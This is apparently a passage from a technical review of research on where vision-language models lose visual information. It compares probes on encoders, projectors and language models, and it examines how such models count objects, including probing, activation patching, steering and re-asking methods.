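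Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. Tong and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA on mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2 features. With 75% DINOv2, the MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating visual tokens from the two encoders avoided this drop and raised the MMVP score to 16.7%. The same change raised the score of the stronger LLaVA-1.5 only from 24.7% to 28.0%. The content of the visual tokens therefore affects performance, but most of the gap to human performance remained.

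The confused pairs are limited evidence of what the encoder loses. The search compared one summary vector per image, but a VLM receives hundreds of patch vectors, which may differ even where the summary vectors are similar. Even two summary vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, which can be enough for a probe that has learned which direction matters. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* cites research that traced some of CLIP's apparent weaknesses to pooling each image into one vector and to CLIP's text encoder, which a VLM does not use. The matching test with short descriptions also depends on that text encoder. The correlation across nine patterns could also have a common cause, since both CLIP and the rest of the VLM will be weak on orientation or viewpoint if few training texts mention them.

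### Probes at three stages

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the encoder is responsible for the failures, using linear probes at the encoder's output, the projector's output and the language model's output states. Each probe's input was the average of an image's vectors at that point. The researchers compared the probes' predictions with the answers the model picked from a list of options.

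Each cell below lists the percentage accuracy of the encoder probe, the projector probe, the probe on the language model's output, and the model's stated answers, in that order. All three models use language models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Task (guessing) | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NEXT | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (6.6) | 96.8 / 95.8 / 91.1 / 90.2 | 97.3 / 96.6 / 94.1 / 94.1 | 98.0 / 98.6 / 95.0 / 70.0 |
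| Dog breeds (6.6) | 91.9 / 88.7 / 25.9 / 19.9 | 90.4 / 87.2 / 37.5 / 31.0 | 93.6 / 92.6 / 28.5 / 12.0 |
| Bird species (6.6) | 92.2 / 87.3 / 34.1 / 34.6 | 90.0 / 85.0 / 22.5 / 18.0 | 92.2 / 94.0 / 60.7 / 13.0 |
| Counting one to four objects (25) | 93.0 / 94.0 / 81.0 / 81.0 | 94.4 / 95.7 / 81.2 / 81.2 | 96.6 / 95.6 / 82.0 / 82.0 |
| Left, right, above or below (25) | 50.2 / 51.0 / 61.0 / 63.0 | 49.8 / 49.8 / 37.6 / 37.6 | 50.4 / 57.0 / 27.7 / 26.8 |

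Probes trained with shuffled labels on LLaVA-NEXT's states never exceeded 16% on recognition or 26% on the other two tasks. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scored 7.7% on the birds and 11.6% on the dogs when given only the text, so the questions alone reveal little about the answers.

The two LLaVA models lose almost no information about common objects. For dog breeds and bird species, probe scores fall three to five points across the projector, and the models' stated answers then score more than 50 points below the projector probe. For counting, the drop after the projector is smaller, at 13 to 15 points. The encoder therefore doesn't explain the models' failures on these tasks.

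Chandhok and colleagues blame the joint training of projector and language model, since text-only language models are good at fine categories. Only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data (0.17%) concern dog breeds. A larger language model helps somewhat. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NEXT names 49.4% of the breeds, compared with 31.0% for the 7-billion version. The probe, unlike the VLM, had a whole training set of labelled dogs. Much of the gap may therefore arise because nobody taught the model to link the vectors that separate the breeds to the breed names it knows from text.

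For dog breeds, the probe on the output states does little better than the stated answers, so the breed is hard to read even from the states in which the model forms its reply. For birds, however, InstructBLIP's output probe scores 60.7% and its answers score 13.0%, so much of the information reached the output states but the model did not state it. Chandhok and colleagues describe the general drop as information lost in the language model, but they did not probe the visual tokens inside it. Those tokens may carry the breed through many layers without any of it reaching the reply.

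The pattern reverses for spatial relations, where LLaVA-1.5 answers better than any probe on its encoder or projector. The encoder probes reach only about 50%. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses the spatial information and that suitable fine-tuning data makes up for part of the loss. Only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, a common training set for CLIP-type encoders, describe spatial arrangements, compared with about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples.

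### Why a failed probe does not show absence

The spatial results cannot support that conclusion for LLaVA-1.5. Its 13-billion-parameter version answered 74.0% of the spatial questions correctly, while probes on its encoder and projector reached only 50.5% and 49.0%. The language model of the 7-billion-parameter version scored 25.6% without the image, which is about chance. The information must therefore have been in the encoder's output, even though the encoder probe failed to recover it.

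The probe's design may explain these scores. Averaging the patch vectors discards their order, so a probe can use location only to the extent that each vector encodes its own position. The encoder and projector probes are also not given the question. If a dog is to the left of a cat, the correct answer is "left" when the question asks about the dog and "right" when it asks about the cat. Unless the image indicates which animal the question asks about, the best such a probe can do is tell horizontal from vertical arrangements and pick the direction at random, which would give 50% accuracy. The encoder probes for all seven model types in the study scored between 47.0% and 50.5%. InstructBLIP's projector probe, at 57.0%, is the only one clearly above 50%.

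An October 2026 study of 3D reasoning shows that a different readout can recover more information. The model receives views from two opposite sides of an object made of 10 to 15 connected blocks in up to 12 colours. In the hardest task, it must count the blocks of each colour, and a single wrong count makes the answer wrong. People got 93.3% of these answers right, while the best of sixteen VLMs got 7.2%.

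The researchers first averaged the patch vectors of each view and trained simple probes on 14 frozen encoders. They used the benchmark's 100 objects and tested each probe on objects left out of its training. As a reference, they retrained every probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and took the score that only 5% of these runs exceeded. The total number of blocks was clearly readable. In six representative encoders, the rank correlation between predicted and true totals was between 0.44 and 0.70, against a reference of at most 0.09. But no probe got more than 3.5% of the complete colour counts exactly right. Taken alone, these results would suggest that encoders register rough quantities but not exact ones.

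The results changed with 800 new training objects and readouts that use individual patches. One readout uses attention, with eight learned queries that each form a weighted average of the patch vectors. A small network then converts these averages into twelve counts. The other readout, token-sum, uses a small network to estimate how much each patch adds to the count of each colour, then sums these contributions over both views. This resembles counting, whereas averaging all the patches mixes their contributions before they reach the probe.

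| Exact colour counts | Qwen3.5-27B, encoder | Qwen3.5-27B, after projector | Gemma4-31B, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on averaged vectors | 21.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| Attention readout | 61.7% | 65.0% | 44.7% |
| Token-sum readout | 77.0% | not tested | 37.3% |

The models themselves got 3.0% (Qwen) and 4.0% (Gemma) right. The amount of training data mattered as much as the type of readout. On Qwen's encoder, the attention readout reached 14.7% with 200 training objects, 42.0% with 400 and 61.7% with 800, and was still improving. No single readout was best for both encoders, so even the highest figure in the table is not an upper limit on what can be read from the encoders.

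A failed probe shows only that this readout, with this much training, did not find the information. To show that the information is absent, a researcher would need something like two images with different correct answers but the same full set of patch vectors. The image pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* approximate this, but only for the summary vectors.

The 3D study also tested whether the language model could learn to use the counts. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 examples, with Qwen's encoder and projector frozen, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 3.0% to 68.6%. The new skill was narrow, and when the researchers asked the tuned model which colours were most common, it was right 35.0% of the time from the images but 74.2% of the time when they gave it its own counts as text.

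### What the projector changes

Qwen3.5's projector merges 676 patch vectors per view into 169 visual tokens, and the attention readout worked as well after the merger as before it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) drew a more negative conclusion about projectors in *Lost in Embeddings*, using two other measurements on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and the 8-billion-parameter Idefics2.

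For the first measurement, they look up the k images most similar to a given image x, once by the encoder's vectors and once by the projector's, and compute the overlap

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

where N stands for the set of nearest neighbours. A value of 1 means that the projector leaves the neighbourhood intact. LLaVA reached 0.616 at best, Idefics2 about 0.5 and Qwen2.5-VL only about 0.1.

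Changed neighbours are not the same as lost information. Multiplying one coordinate of every vector by 100 reorders the neighbours completely, and dividing by 100 restores them. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the vectors still find pictures of the same bird species. With LLaVA and Idefics2, retrieval became worse after the projector, but with Qwen2.5-VL, where the neighbours had changed most, it more than doubled. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen's developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model. (In their text they put LLaVA's loss at 41.4%, but the scores they list, 21.82% before and 17.22% after, amount to a relative drop of 21%.)

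The second measurement shows where in the image information is lost. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the projector's output and recorded the squared error for each patch.

| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image, before → after the projector | 589,824 → 2,359,296 | 663,552 → 262,144 | 737,280 → 516,096 |
| Same bird species among the five nearest, before → after | 21.82% → 17.22% | 30.81% → 25.28% | 11.74% → 26.44% |
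| Average reconstruction error, COCO photographs | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |
| Caption score for the quarter of images with the highest / lowest error | 73.98 / 86.96 | 40.84 / 66.13 | 12.45 / 13.56 |

In LLaVA and Idefics2, images with high reconstruction error tended to receive worse captions. The correlations are weak (−0.08 and −0.21 on COCO), and cluttered photographs may simply be hard both to reconstruct and to describe. Clutter is less likely to explain the results of a test on photographs taken by blind people, because the dataset marks the region that contains the answer to each question. In LLaVA, high error inside that region was associated with wrong answers, while high error elsewhere was associated with right ones. One question asked for the fifth number in the picture, an 8. LLaVA answered "18", and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. Qwen2.5-VL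 showed no clear relation in either test.

The errors can't be compared between models because Li and colleagues used a simple three-layer network for LLaVA and large transformers for the other two. When they also tried a transformer on LLaVA, its error on the same kind of photographs was 0.237 instead of 0.050, although the projector had not changed. Qwen's error is suspicious for another reason. Li and colleagues normalised the vectors, so if the figure is an average over dimensions, as its size suggests, always predicting the mean vector would give an error of about 1. The network for Qwen apparently recovered nothing, yet the same projector output worked well for finding birds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a loss in the projector from a limitation of the reconstruction network.

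Idefics2's projector plausibly loses some information, since it outputs fewer than half as many numbers as it receives. LLaVA's projector does lose some, as both bird retrieval and the probes for dogs and birds show, but far too little to explain why the model's answers score more than 50 points below the projector probe.

### Image values inside the language model

The language model keeps changing the visual tokens' states in every layer. Fu and colleagues' untrained readouts worked about as well on these states as on the encoder. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu and colleagues examined "image values", the visual tokens' values in the attention formula, which are what later positions collect from the image.

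They tested the values from every layer and attention head of LLaVA-OneVision 7B on six tasks, five of them without any training. For example, they matched parts of objects between two images by picking the most similar value in the second image. They outlined the objects of a named class by selecting the patches whose values had the largest dot product with the model's own vector for the class name. The table shows the results on each task's own scale, where higher is better.

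| Task | Visual tokens entering the language model | Best image values | Original SigLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating object from background (five examples) | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining a shared object in several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining objects by class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining an object by description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching parts between images | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
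| Following objects through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The best values beat the tokens that enter the language model on all six tasks. Picking the best of many heads and layers inflates their scores, but the nine-point lead in matching parts is large. The gain must come from making existing information easier to read. For outlining objects, the values improve up to layers 14 and 15 and then get sharply worse. For matching, they improve in layers 7 to 10 and then decline slowly.

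The last column shows a loss before the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's developers fine-tuned its SigLIP encoder as part of the VLM, and its visual tokens do worse on every task than the original SigLIP's vectors. On three tasks, even the best values inside the language model remain below those of the original SigLIP. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the fine-tuning and the projector, so either could be responsible.

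Some image keys in the later layers reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues found keys that hardly vary between 1,000 different photographs and so carry little information about any of them. When they stopped text positions from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, accuracy on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the image, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Text before the image can also improve the image values. A sentence stating that the picture showed a highway at night raised the score for outlining objects in such scenes from 63.4 to 68.2, while a sentence describing a city street by day lowered it to 62.1.

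Liu and colleagues then compared the values with the model's answers item by item. For the art-style and visual-similarity tasks, the readout averages each picture's image values and picks the option more similar to the reference. The second and last rows below follow from the other figures.

| Share of questions | Matching parts | Art style | Visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 36.0% | 53.8% | 79.3% |
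| Values right | 41.0% | 81.1% | 91.1% |
| Values right, model wrong | 7.5% | 33.3% | 18.5% |
| Model right, values wrong | 2.5% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Values right, as a share of the model's errors | 12% | 72% | 89% |

On a third of the art-style questions, the model answered wrongly although a readout of its image values gave the right answer. With two options, a random guess would also be right on half of the model's errors. After correcting for lucky guesses, the right answer is readable in about 44% of the errors on art style and 79% of those on visual similarity. For matching parts, the readout was right in only 12% of the model's errors, but the readout's task was harder because it searched the whole second image while the model chose from a few marked points.

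### How far the language model can repair weak features

If the encoder's vectors are poor, the language model might improve them before it answers. Sho Takishita and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* on parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear or a horse's hoof. A patch of brown fur can belong to many parts of many animals, so recognising the part requires information from surrounding patches.

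They used 567 images with 2,840 outlined parts and applied the logit lens to the visual tokens inside each outline. The score for a patch is

1 − log(rank) / log(|V|)

where the rank is the position of the correct word, such as "ear", in the lens's list, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The patch with the highest score represents the part. In LLaVA-1.5 and BakLLaVA, the average was around 0.8 or higher. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, 0.8 corresponds to roughly eighth place.

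Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model barely lowered the score, so the encoder had already supplied most of the context. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model made the score collapse. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the score started low but recovered to near its normal level over the layers of the language model. This recovery was stronger in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 than in the two 7-billion-parameter models.

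The language model can thus take over work that the encoder normally does, at least when the patch vectors still hold the necessary information. Blocking attention leaves each patch's own content intact and lets the other patches encode the rest of the animal as usual. The language model could not recover a detail that no patch vector holds. The lens also cannot distinguish recognition from a good guess, because a language model that has identified a cat may rank "ear" and "tail" highly at any patch that shows fur.

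### Attention to the right place in wrong answers

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied image values, examined whether models attend to the relevant part of the image when they answer wrongly. They used VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have marked the region containing the evidence for each answer. For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and compared the attention per visual token inside and outside the marked region, separately for right and wrong answers.

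Early layers attend mostly to the text and spread the rest of their attention thinly across the image. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, attention in layers 16 to 26 concentrates on a few small regions. Across several model families, the deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. These failures included a refusal to answer although the evidence was visible, a partial answer, and a "nano receiver" supplied for the word "logitech", presumably because the two often occur together in text.

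The title claims more than this measurement supports. An attention weight shows where a position collects information, but not whether the values there contain the relevant detail. A model can attend to the right line of a blurred label even when the vectors it receives contain too little information to read the text. The comparison also averages over all wrong answers, so it does not show in what share of them attention found the evidence.

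The researchers used the finding to develop a method for improving answers, called visual evidence augmentation. The method uses about 100 marked examples to select the 10% of layers whose attention best separates evidence from other patches. For a new question, it averages these layers' attention to each patch. If a patch gets more than ten times the attention of every neighbour, the method treats it as noise and replaces its value with the neighbours' average. It then smooths the resulting map, lays it over the image to highlight the attended region, and gives the model this image with the same question. This consistently improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training.

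The improvement confirms that the attention maps point to useful places. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the answer, because the highlighted image passes through the encoder again and produces new visual tokens. When Chandhok and colleagues blurred everything except the main object in COCO photographs, the probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder, which does not involve the language model, improved from 77.5% to 87.8%. The model's stated answers improved from 67.5% to 74.2%.

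## Counting: from objects seen to the number stated

To count the black stones in a picture of a Go board, a VLM has to register each stone, add them up and state the total as a number. A readout may perform any of these steps in place of the model, so what a recovered count means depends on which steps the readout performs. The block counts in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), for example, depended heavily on the choice of readout. Pang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the three steps. Other researchers have looked for the total inside the language model and tried to make the model's answer reflect it.

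### A model trained on at most 49 stones

Outsiders rarely know which object counts appeared in a VLM's training data, so Pang and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, with two layers in the encoder and two in the language model. Its images are Go boards with 19×19 points. Every stone fills exactly one patch, so each of the 361 points has its own visual token. The model has to count the black stones and ignore the white ones. The number of white stones differs from the number of black stones by up to 30 in either direction, so the model can't infer the answer from the total area covered by stones.

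The language model first learned to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters with up to 99 copies of it. Then the whole model learned to count black stones on boards with 0 to 49 of them, while continuing to train on text. Answers above 49, such as "75", therefore appeared in training only for strings.

The model was always right on new boards with up to 49 stones, but its accuracy was 0% on boards with 50 or more. Its accuracy at counting in text was 100% for counts up to 99 and dropped sharply at 100, so it had not learned a general rule for counting text either.

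### The hidden number on a board of 75 stones

To find out whether the encoder still registers the stones, Pang and colleagues applied their yes/no probe f to the encoder's vector zᵢ for each point (1 for a black stone, 0 for anything else). They trained it only on boards with up to 49 black stones. The sum of its outputs is the hidden number:

N_H = Σᵢ f(zᵢ), for i = 1 to 361

With N_G for the true count and N_P for the model's stated count, they define two errors:

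vision gap = |N_H − N_G|

language gap = |N_H − N_P|

On a board with 75 black stones, 60 white stones and 226 empty points, a probe that is right everywhere outputs 75 ones and 286 zeros. The hidden number is then 75 and the vision gap is 0. If the model answers "49", one of its most common errors on such boards, the language gap is |75 − 49| = 26. If the probe had missed two black stones and labeled one white stone as black, the hidden number would be 74, the vision gap 1 and the language gap 25. Because both gaps compare totals, a probe that misses three black stones and wrongly labels three other points as black still has a vision gap of 0.

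In the experiment, the vision gap stayed near zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap jumped at 50. The wrong answers clustered at 49, at small numbers such as 5 and 6, and at empty outputs. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model stops counting and gives memorised answers instead.

A simpler explanation for the small numbers may be that the model stops after the first digit. It writes numbers digit by digit, and the highest count in its training on images was 49, so every answer that began with 5 or a higher digit had only one digit. An answer of "5" for a board with 56 stones could therefore be the correct first digit with the second missing. Sorting the small answers by the true count would show whether this happens.

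### Whether the model holds a total

The hidden number shows that the encoder's vectors distinguish black stones from everything else, but not that the model has a total, because the researchers do the adding. A stone looks the same on a crowded board as on a sparse one, so it is unsurprising that a probe trained on 49 stones also works on 120. A similar probe on the raw pixels of each patch would probably have a vision gap near zero too, and nobody would say that the pixels contain the number 75.

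Pang and colleagues also applied their probing method to every layer of the small model and got 100% accuracy at each one. They take this to mean that the exact number is encoded up to the final step. If these probes detect stones one position at a time, as the original probe does, the result shows only that each position still encodes whether it holds a black stone.

Probes on averaged patch vectors have the same limitation, though less obviously. Suppose a direction w gives w·zᵢ = 1 for a black stone and 0 for any other point. For the average vector z̄ over 361 points, w·z̄ = N_G/361, which is about 0.208 for 75 stones. Averaging has already added up the stones, so the probe only has to rescale the result. This limitation applies to part of the evidence from Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that compared encoders on depth and matching. Their benchmark, *NumerosityVLM*,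 has 10,800 images with 1 to 100 objects each. In seven open models, they found that a linear classifier could read the number of objects from early layers of the encoder.

In the masking test, one of two other tests that use the model's own answers, Pang and colleagues hid the tokens of k black stones from the attention mechanism and checked whether the answer fell by exactly k. It almost always did when they hid up to three stones, and it did in about three quarters of cases when they hid five. Each stone's token therefore adds one to the answer, so the model does combine stones into a total. But the test covers only boards with up to 49 stones, where the answers were correct before masking. Masking also removes everything a token contains, so the test doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

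In the comparison test, the model receives a board and a string and has to say whether the string contains as many copies of a letter as the board has black stones. Half of the pairs match, so guessing gives 50%. The training pairs again included no board with more than 49 black stones, but accuracy stayed above 70% over much of the range from 50 to 99, then fell to chance above 100. The model can therefore use some information about quantities that it cannot state.

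If the non-matching pairs usually differ by many items, that information can be a rough impression of density rather than an exact total. The strings in the text training have as many characters as the board has points. If the comparison strings do too, the model can compare two proportions, which attention produces easily because it forms weighted averages.

Pang and colleagues propose the fractured magnitude hypothesis to explain the collapse. They suggest that the model represents quantities in images and quantities in text separately, and cannot connect the two for numbers it was not shown as a pair in training. To test this, they switched off attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, to find the smallest set needed for counting in images and the smallest set needed for counting in text. In 73.58% of 6,400 examples, the two sets had no head in common.

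This figure is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because the language model has only four heads (two layers with two heads each, according to the paper's appendix). If each task needed one head, picked at random, the two sets would have no overlap 75% of the time. Showing a real separation would require a baseline, such as the overlap between two batches of text examples.

### What carries over to Qwen3-VL-32B

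Pang and colleagues repeated part of the work on Qwen3-VL-32B, using 6×6 boards with 0 to 20 black stones. They scaled each stone to fill one visual token and asked the model to list the count for each row before giving its final answer. They chose this model because the other open models they tried failed even with fewer than ten stones.

| | Small model | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stones | 100% up to 49, 0% beyond | Falls after about 5, near 0% by 15 |
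| Vision gap | About 0 up to 120 stones | Below 0.1 stones on average |
| Probes inside the language model | 100% in both layers | Above 99% in the first 40 layers, somewhat lower in the last 20 or so |
| Wrong answers | Cluster at 49, at small numbers and at empty outputs | Spread widely |
| Comparing a board with a string | Above 70% over much of the range from 50 to 99 | Not tested |
| Masking stones | Answer falls by the number masked | Not tested |
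| Overlap of attention heads | None in 73.58% of examples | Not tested |

Both models give wrong counts even though the stones are readable. The most direct tests of whether the model holds a total were run only on the small model. The larger model, Qwen3-VL, must have seen many images with 6 to 20 objects in training, so its failure is not one of extrapolation. The two models' errors also differ. Pang and colleagues wrote of the small model that mere uncertainty would produce errors around the true number, while a broken link would produce a few fixed answers. By that standard, the wide spread of Qwen3-VL's answers looks more like rough estimation than a broken link.

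The boards also seem unusually hard. In *NumerosityVLM*, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right number in 84% of cases, but it was choosing among twelve options from 1 to 100, most of them far enough apart that an estimate was enough, and the images contained no distracting objects. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, asked seven models to count magenta circles and found that adding same-sized red circles as distractors lowered average accuracy by 23 points.

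### Where a total forms inside the model

If the researchers' sum can't show that a model holds a total, a better method is to have the model decode the suspected total. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) does this with CountScope, a form of activation patching. The researchers take the states of one or more tokens from the image under study, insert them in place of an object's token in a simple image, and ask the model how many objects there are. The model's answer indicates the count that the inserted states carry. Because CountScope uses no trained probe, the count has to be in a form that the model can use. Hasani and colleagues had first tried the logit lens and the tuned lens, but found both too noisy for numbers.

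The main results are for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on images of one to nine simple shapes. With five identical shapes, the states at the first shape most often produced the answer "1", those at the second "2", and those at the last "5", with a probability of 0.76. The count followed the order of the visual tokens, except that the states at the fourth shape produced "5" more often than "4". In lists of words, the same kind of running count was almost perfect for the first seven items.

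Moving part of this running count to another image makes the model more likely to continue from it. Hasani and colleagues replaced the first k objects of a target image with the last k objects of a source image. If the source has five objects, the target has four and k is 2, a model that recounts should answer 4, while one that continues from the inserted count should answer 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. They score the effect by averaging the rise in the probability of the continued count and the fall in the probability of the recount, so 0 means no effect. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.22 when one object was replaced, 0.42 with two and 0.49 with three. The model's total therefore depends partly on a count stored in the visual tokens.

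In larger images, patches of empty background carried the count more strongly than the objects did. The average probability for the correct number was 0.61 for the background patches and 0.42 for the objects. A researcher who looks only at the objects' tokens would miss the information in the background.

Small counts became readable at around layer 5 and larger ones later, up to about layer 16 for nine objects. Hasani and colleagues infer that the number of layers limits how far a model can count. They also found that the signal in images weakens beyond five objects, which is about where Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy begins to fall in Pang and colleagues' test. The match may be a coincidence because the two models differ, but it suggests another explanation for the wrong answers, that the model registers all the stones but never forms a reliable total for larger numbers. The error would then arise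 before the model names the number, whereas Pang and colleagues place it at the naming step.

*Counting Circuits* likewise treats forming a total as a separate step, with some attention heads locating objects and others combining them. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) gives one reason this step gets harder as numbers grow. Because attention weights sum to one, each additional object changes the result less. For example, if a head gives equal weight to each of N objects and to one fixed reference token, the objects' share is N/(N + 1). Going from 5 to 6 objects raises this share by 0.024, but going from 50 to 51 raises it by only 0.0004. The paper also attributes errors to patches that cut objects apart. Split objects can't explain errors on Pang and colleagues' boards, where every stone fills one patch, but the shrinking differences could.

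Dividing the task into smaller counts improves accuracy. When Hasani and colleagues drew lines splitting each image into four regions, accuracy on 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0% to 50.4%. It was only 15.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step about the undivided image. The running count tends to restart after an interruption, so each region can have its own small count. But the lines also change the encoder's input, so part of the improvement could come from clearer visual tokens. Other aids are less reliable. With simple marking tools, one model in *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) learned to count fifty dots exactly, but most of the others did no better or got worse.

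### From the last hidden state to a digit

The last step turns the hidden state at the answer position into a number. An input-matched probe on this state has no advantage in adding up the objects. Alghisi and colleagues used such a probe to find which component limits counting. Their images show one to nine coloured shapes on a black 9×9 grid, and the five generative models they probed answered between 46% and 75% of the questions correctly.

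In LLaVA-OneVision, a linear probe on the final position at the last layer was almost perfect, but the model's stated answers were 30 points less accurate. The other models behaved similarly. Probes on the averaged encoder vectors also did well, except in PaliGemma 2, where accuracy rose from 51% at the encoder to 99% inside the language model. The language model evidently makes the count easier to read. Alghisi and colleagues concluded that the output layer is the main source of errors.

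But the near-perfect probe scores may be inflated. Every arrangement of shapes occurs in 24 versions that differ only in the shapes' type and colour. Alghisi and colleagues divided the images into three parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other two. Unless they kept all 24 versions of an arrangement in the same part, the probe could match test images to arrangements from its training and output the counts it had learned for them.

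Their fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem. They trained only the output layer, using images with new positions and new combinations of shape and colour, and then tested the models on the original images. The output layer computes a weighted sum for each word, so training it alone amounts to training a linear probe inside the model.

| Model | Shapes: before → after | Photographs: before → after |
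|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 52.3% → 73.5% | 67.1% → 70.5% |
| LLaVA-Interleave 7B | 45.7% → 66.6% | 46.3% → 51.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 67.5% → 81.1% | 46.1% → 49.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 74.9% → 89.3% | 66.7% → 74.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 64.7% → 80.1% | 62.6% → 65.6% |

On the shapes, accuracy rose by 17 points on average, which removed 44% of the errors. Much of the information about the count was available at the answer position in a form that a better output layer could use. On photographs, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points after the models trained on a separate set of 3,000 photographs, which removed 11% of the errors. Judging by what this training could correct, the output layer is a major source of errors in simple drawings but a minor one in realistic images.

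Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, found a similar discrepancy in videos of repeated actions, such as exercises. Their probe reads the same state that the output layer uses, and its estimates of the number of repetitions are much better than the stated answers, which cluster on a few numbers. Shortcuts are less likely here than in the experiment with shapes, because all clips from one source video stay on the same side of the split between training and test, and the artificial clips all last four seconds, so their length gives no clue to the count.

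### Separate probes for the true count, the stated count and the error

When a model answers "6" for an image with seven objects, its hidden state may contain both numbers. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained three probes on the hidden state at the answer position: one to predict the true count, one to predict the count the model would state, and one to predict whether the answer would be wrong. They tested InternVL2 with 1 and 4 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion, using four synthetic datasets with one to nine shapes per image and CountBench, a collection of real images.

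El-Shangiti and colleagues compared several kinds of probe. A probe that predicts the count as a single weighted sum did poorly, but one with a separate weighted sum for each number scored above 80% on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A small network also scored above 80%, as did a "circular" probe, which projects the state onto a plane and reads the number from the angle. The probes could read the true count from earlier layers than the stated count, which was clearest near the final layer.

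In InternVL2-1B, the error probe reached an F1 above 90%. The model is wrong on about 74% of the synthetic images, so if the F1 is for detecting errors, a probe that always predicts an error would score 85%. El-Shangiti and colleagues also found that error probes on the vision encoder probably detect crowded images, on which models make more mistakes. Probes at the answer position could use the same shortcut, since the true count can be decoded there.

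To compare the directions used by the probes for the true and the stated count, they applied a measure called SVCCA. For each probe, it extracts k perpendicular directions that account for most of the probe's weights, which form the columns of a matrix U. The alignment is then

alignment = (1/k) Σᵢ σᵢ(U_trueᵀ U_stated)

where σᵢ denotes the i-th singular value, the cosine of the angle between the i-th best-matching pair of directions. A value of 1 means that both probes use the same set of directions, and 0 means that their directions are perpendicular. The small networks and circular probes had values near 0, and the linear ones had higher but still limited alignment. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the correct count along directions only weakly connected to its answer.

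Two probes can have low alignment even without a conflict inside the model. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and probes with very different weights can make the same predictions. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 92% of the questions in one dataset correctly, so the two probes train on almost identical labels, and low alignment there would more likely reflect the probes than a conflict inside the model. The alignment between two probes trained separately on the true count would be a useful baseline.

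### Steering towards the correct number

El-Shangiti and colleagues then used the probe for the true count to steer InternVL2-1B, the smallest of their models. If y is the true count, ŷ the model's first answer and w_c the probe's weights for the number c, the direction is

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

and the new hidden state is x + α · RMS(x) · d. RMS(x) is the typical size of one entry of x, and α sets the strength, between 5 and 65. These are large changes. In a state with 900 dimensions, α = 30 adds a vector as long as the state itself.

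Steering the model along the probe's direction raised counting accuracy from about 27% to a peak near 46% on images with varied colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other datasets. Random directions never raised accuracy, and they lowered it at higher strengths. The probe's direction also lowered accuracy at very high strengths.

The formula contains the true count, so the researchers supply the information that the model failed to use. For an image with seven objects and the answer "6", they push the state away from "6" and towards "7". The gain shows that the probe's directions can influence the answer, but not that the model had the correct count and needed only a stronger signal, because pushing towards "7" might also work on an image with four objects. Steering towards deliberately wrong numbers would test this. If the model followed those just as readily, the directions would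 control the output regardless of what count the state contained before.

### Asking again when a probe predicts an error

A more practical method uses the error probe, which doesn't need the true count once it has been trained. When the probe predicts a mistake, the model gets the image and question again, along with its previous answer and the statement "That's definitely wrong." This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points, and by 5.3 points on average over the synthetic datasets.

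El-Shangiti and colleagues compared this with asking again about every image and with asking again about a random selection of the same size. The averages below cover the four synthetic datasets.

| Model | First answer | Every image again | Random selection again | Predicted errors again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.0% | +0.6 | +0.1 | +7.3 |
| InternVL2-4B | 39.3% | +7.5 | +5.4 | +8.2 |
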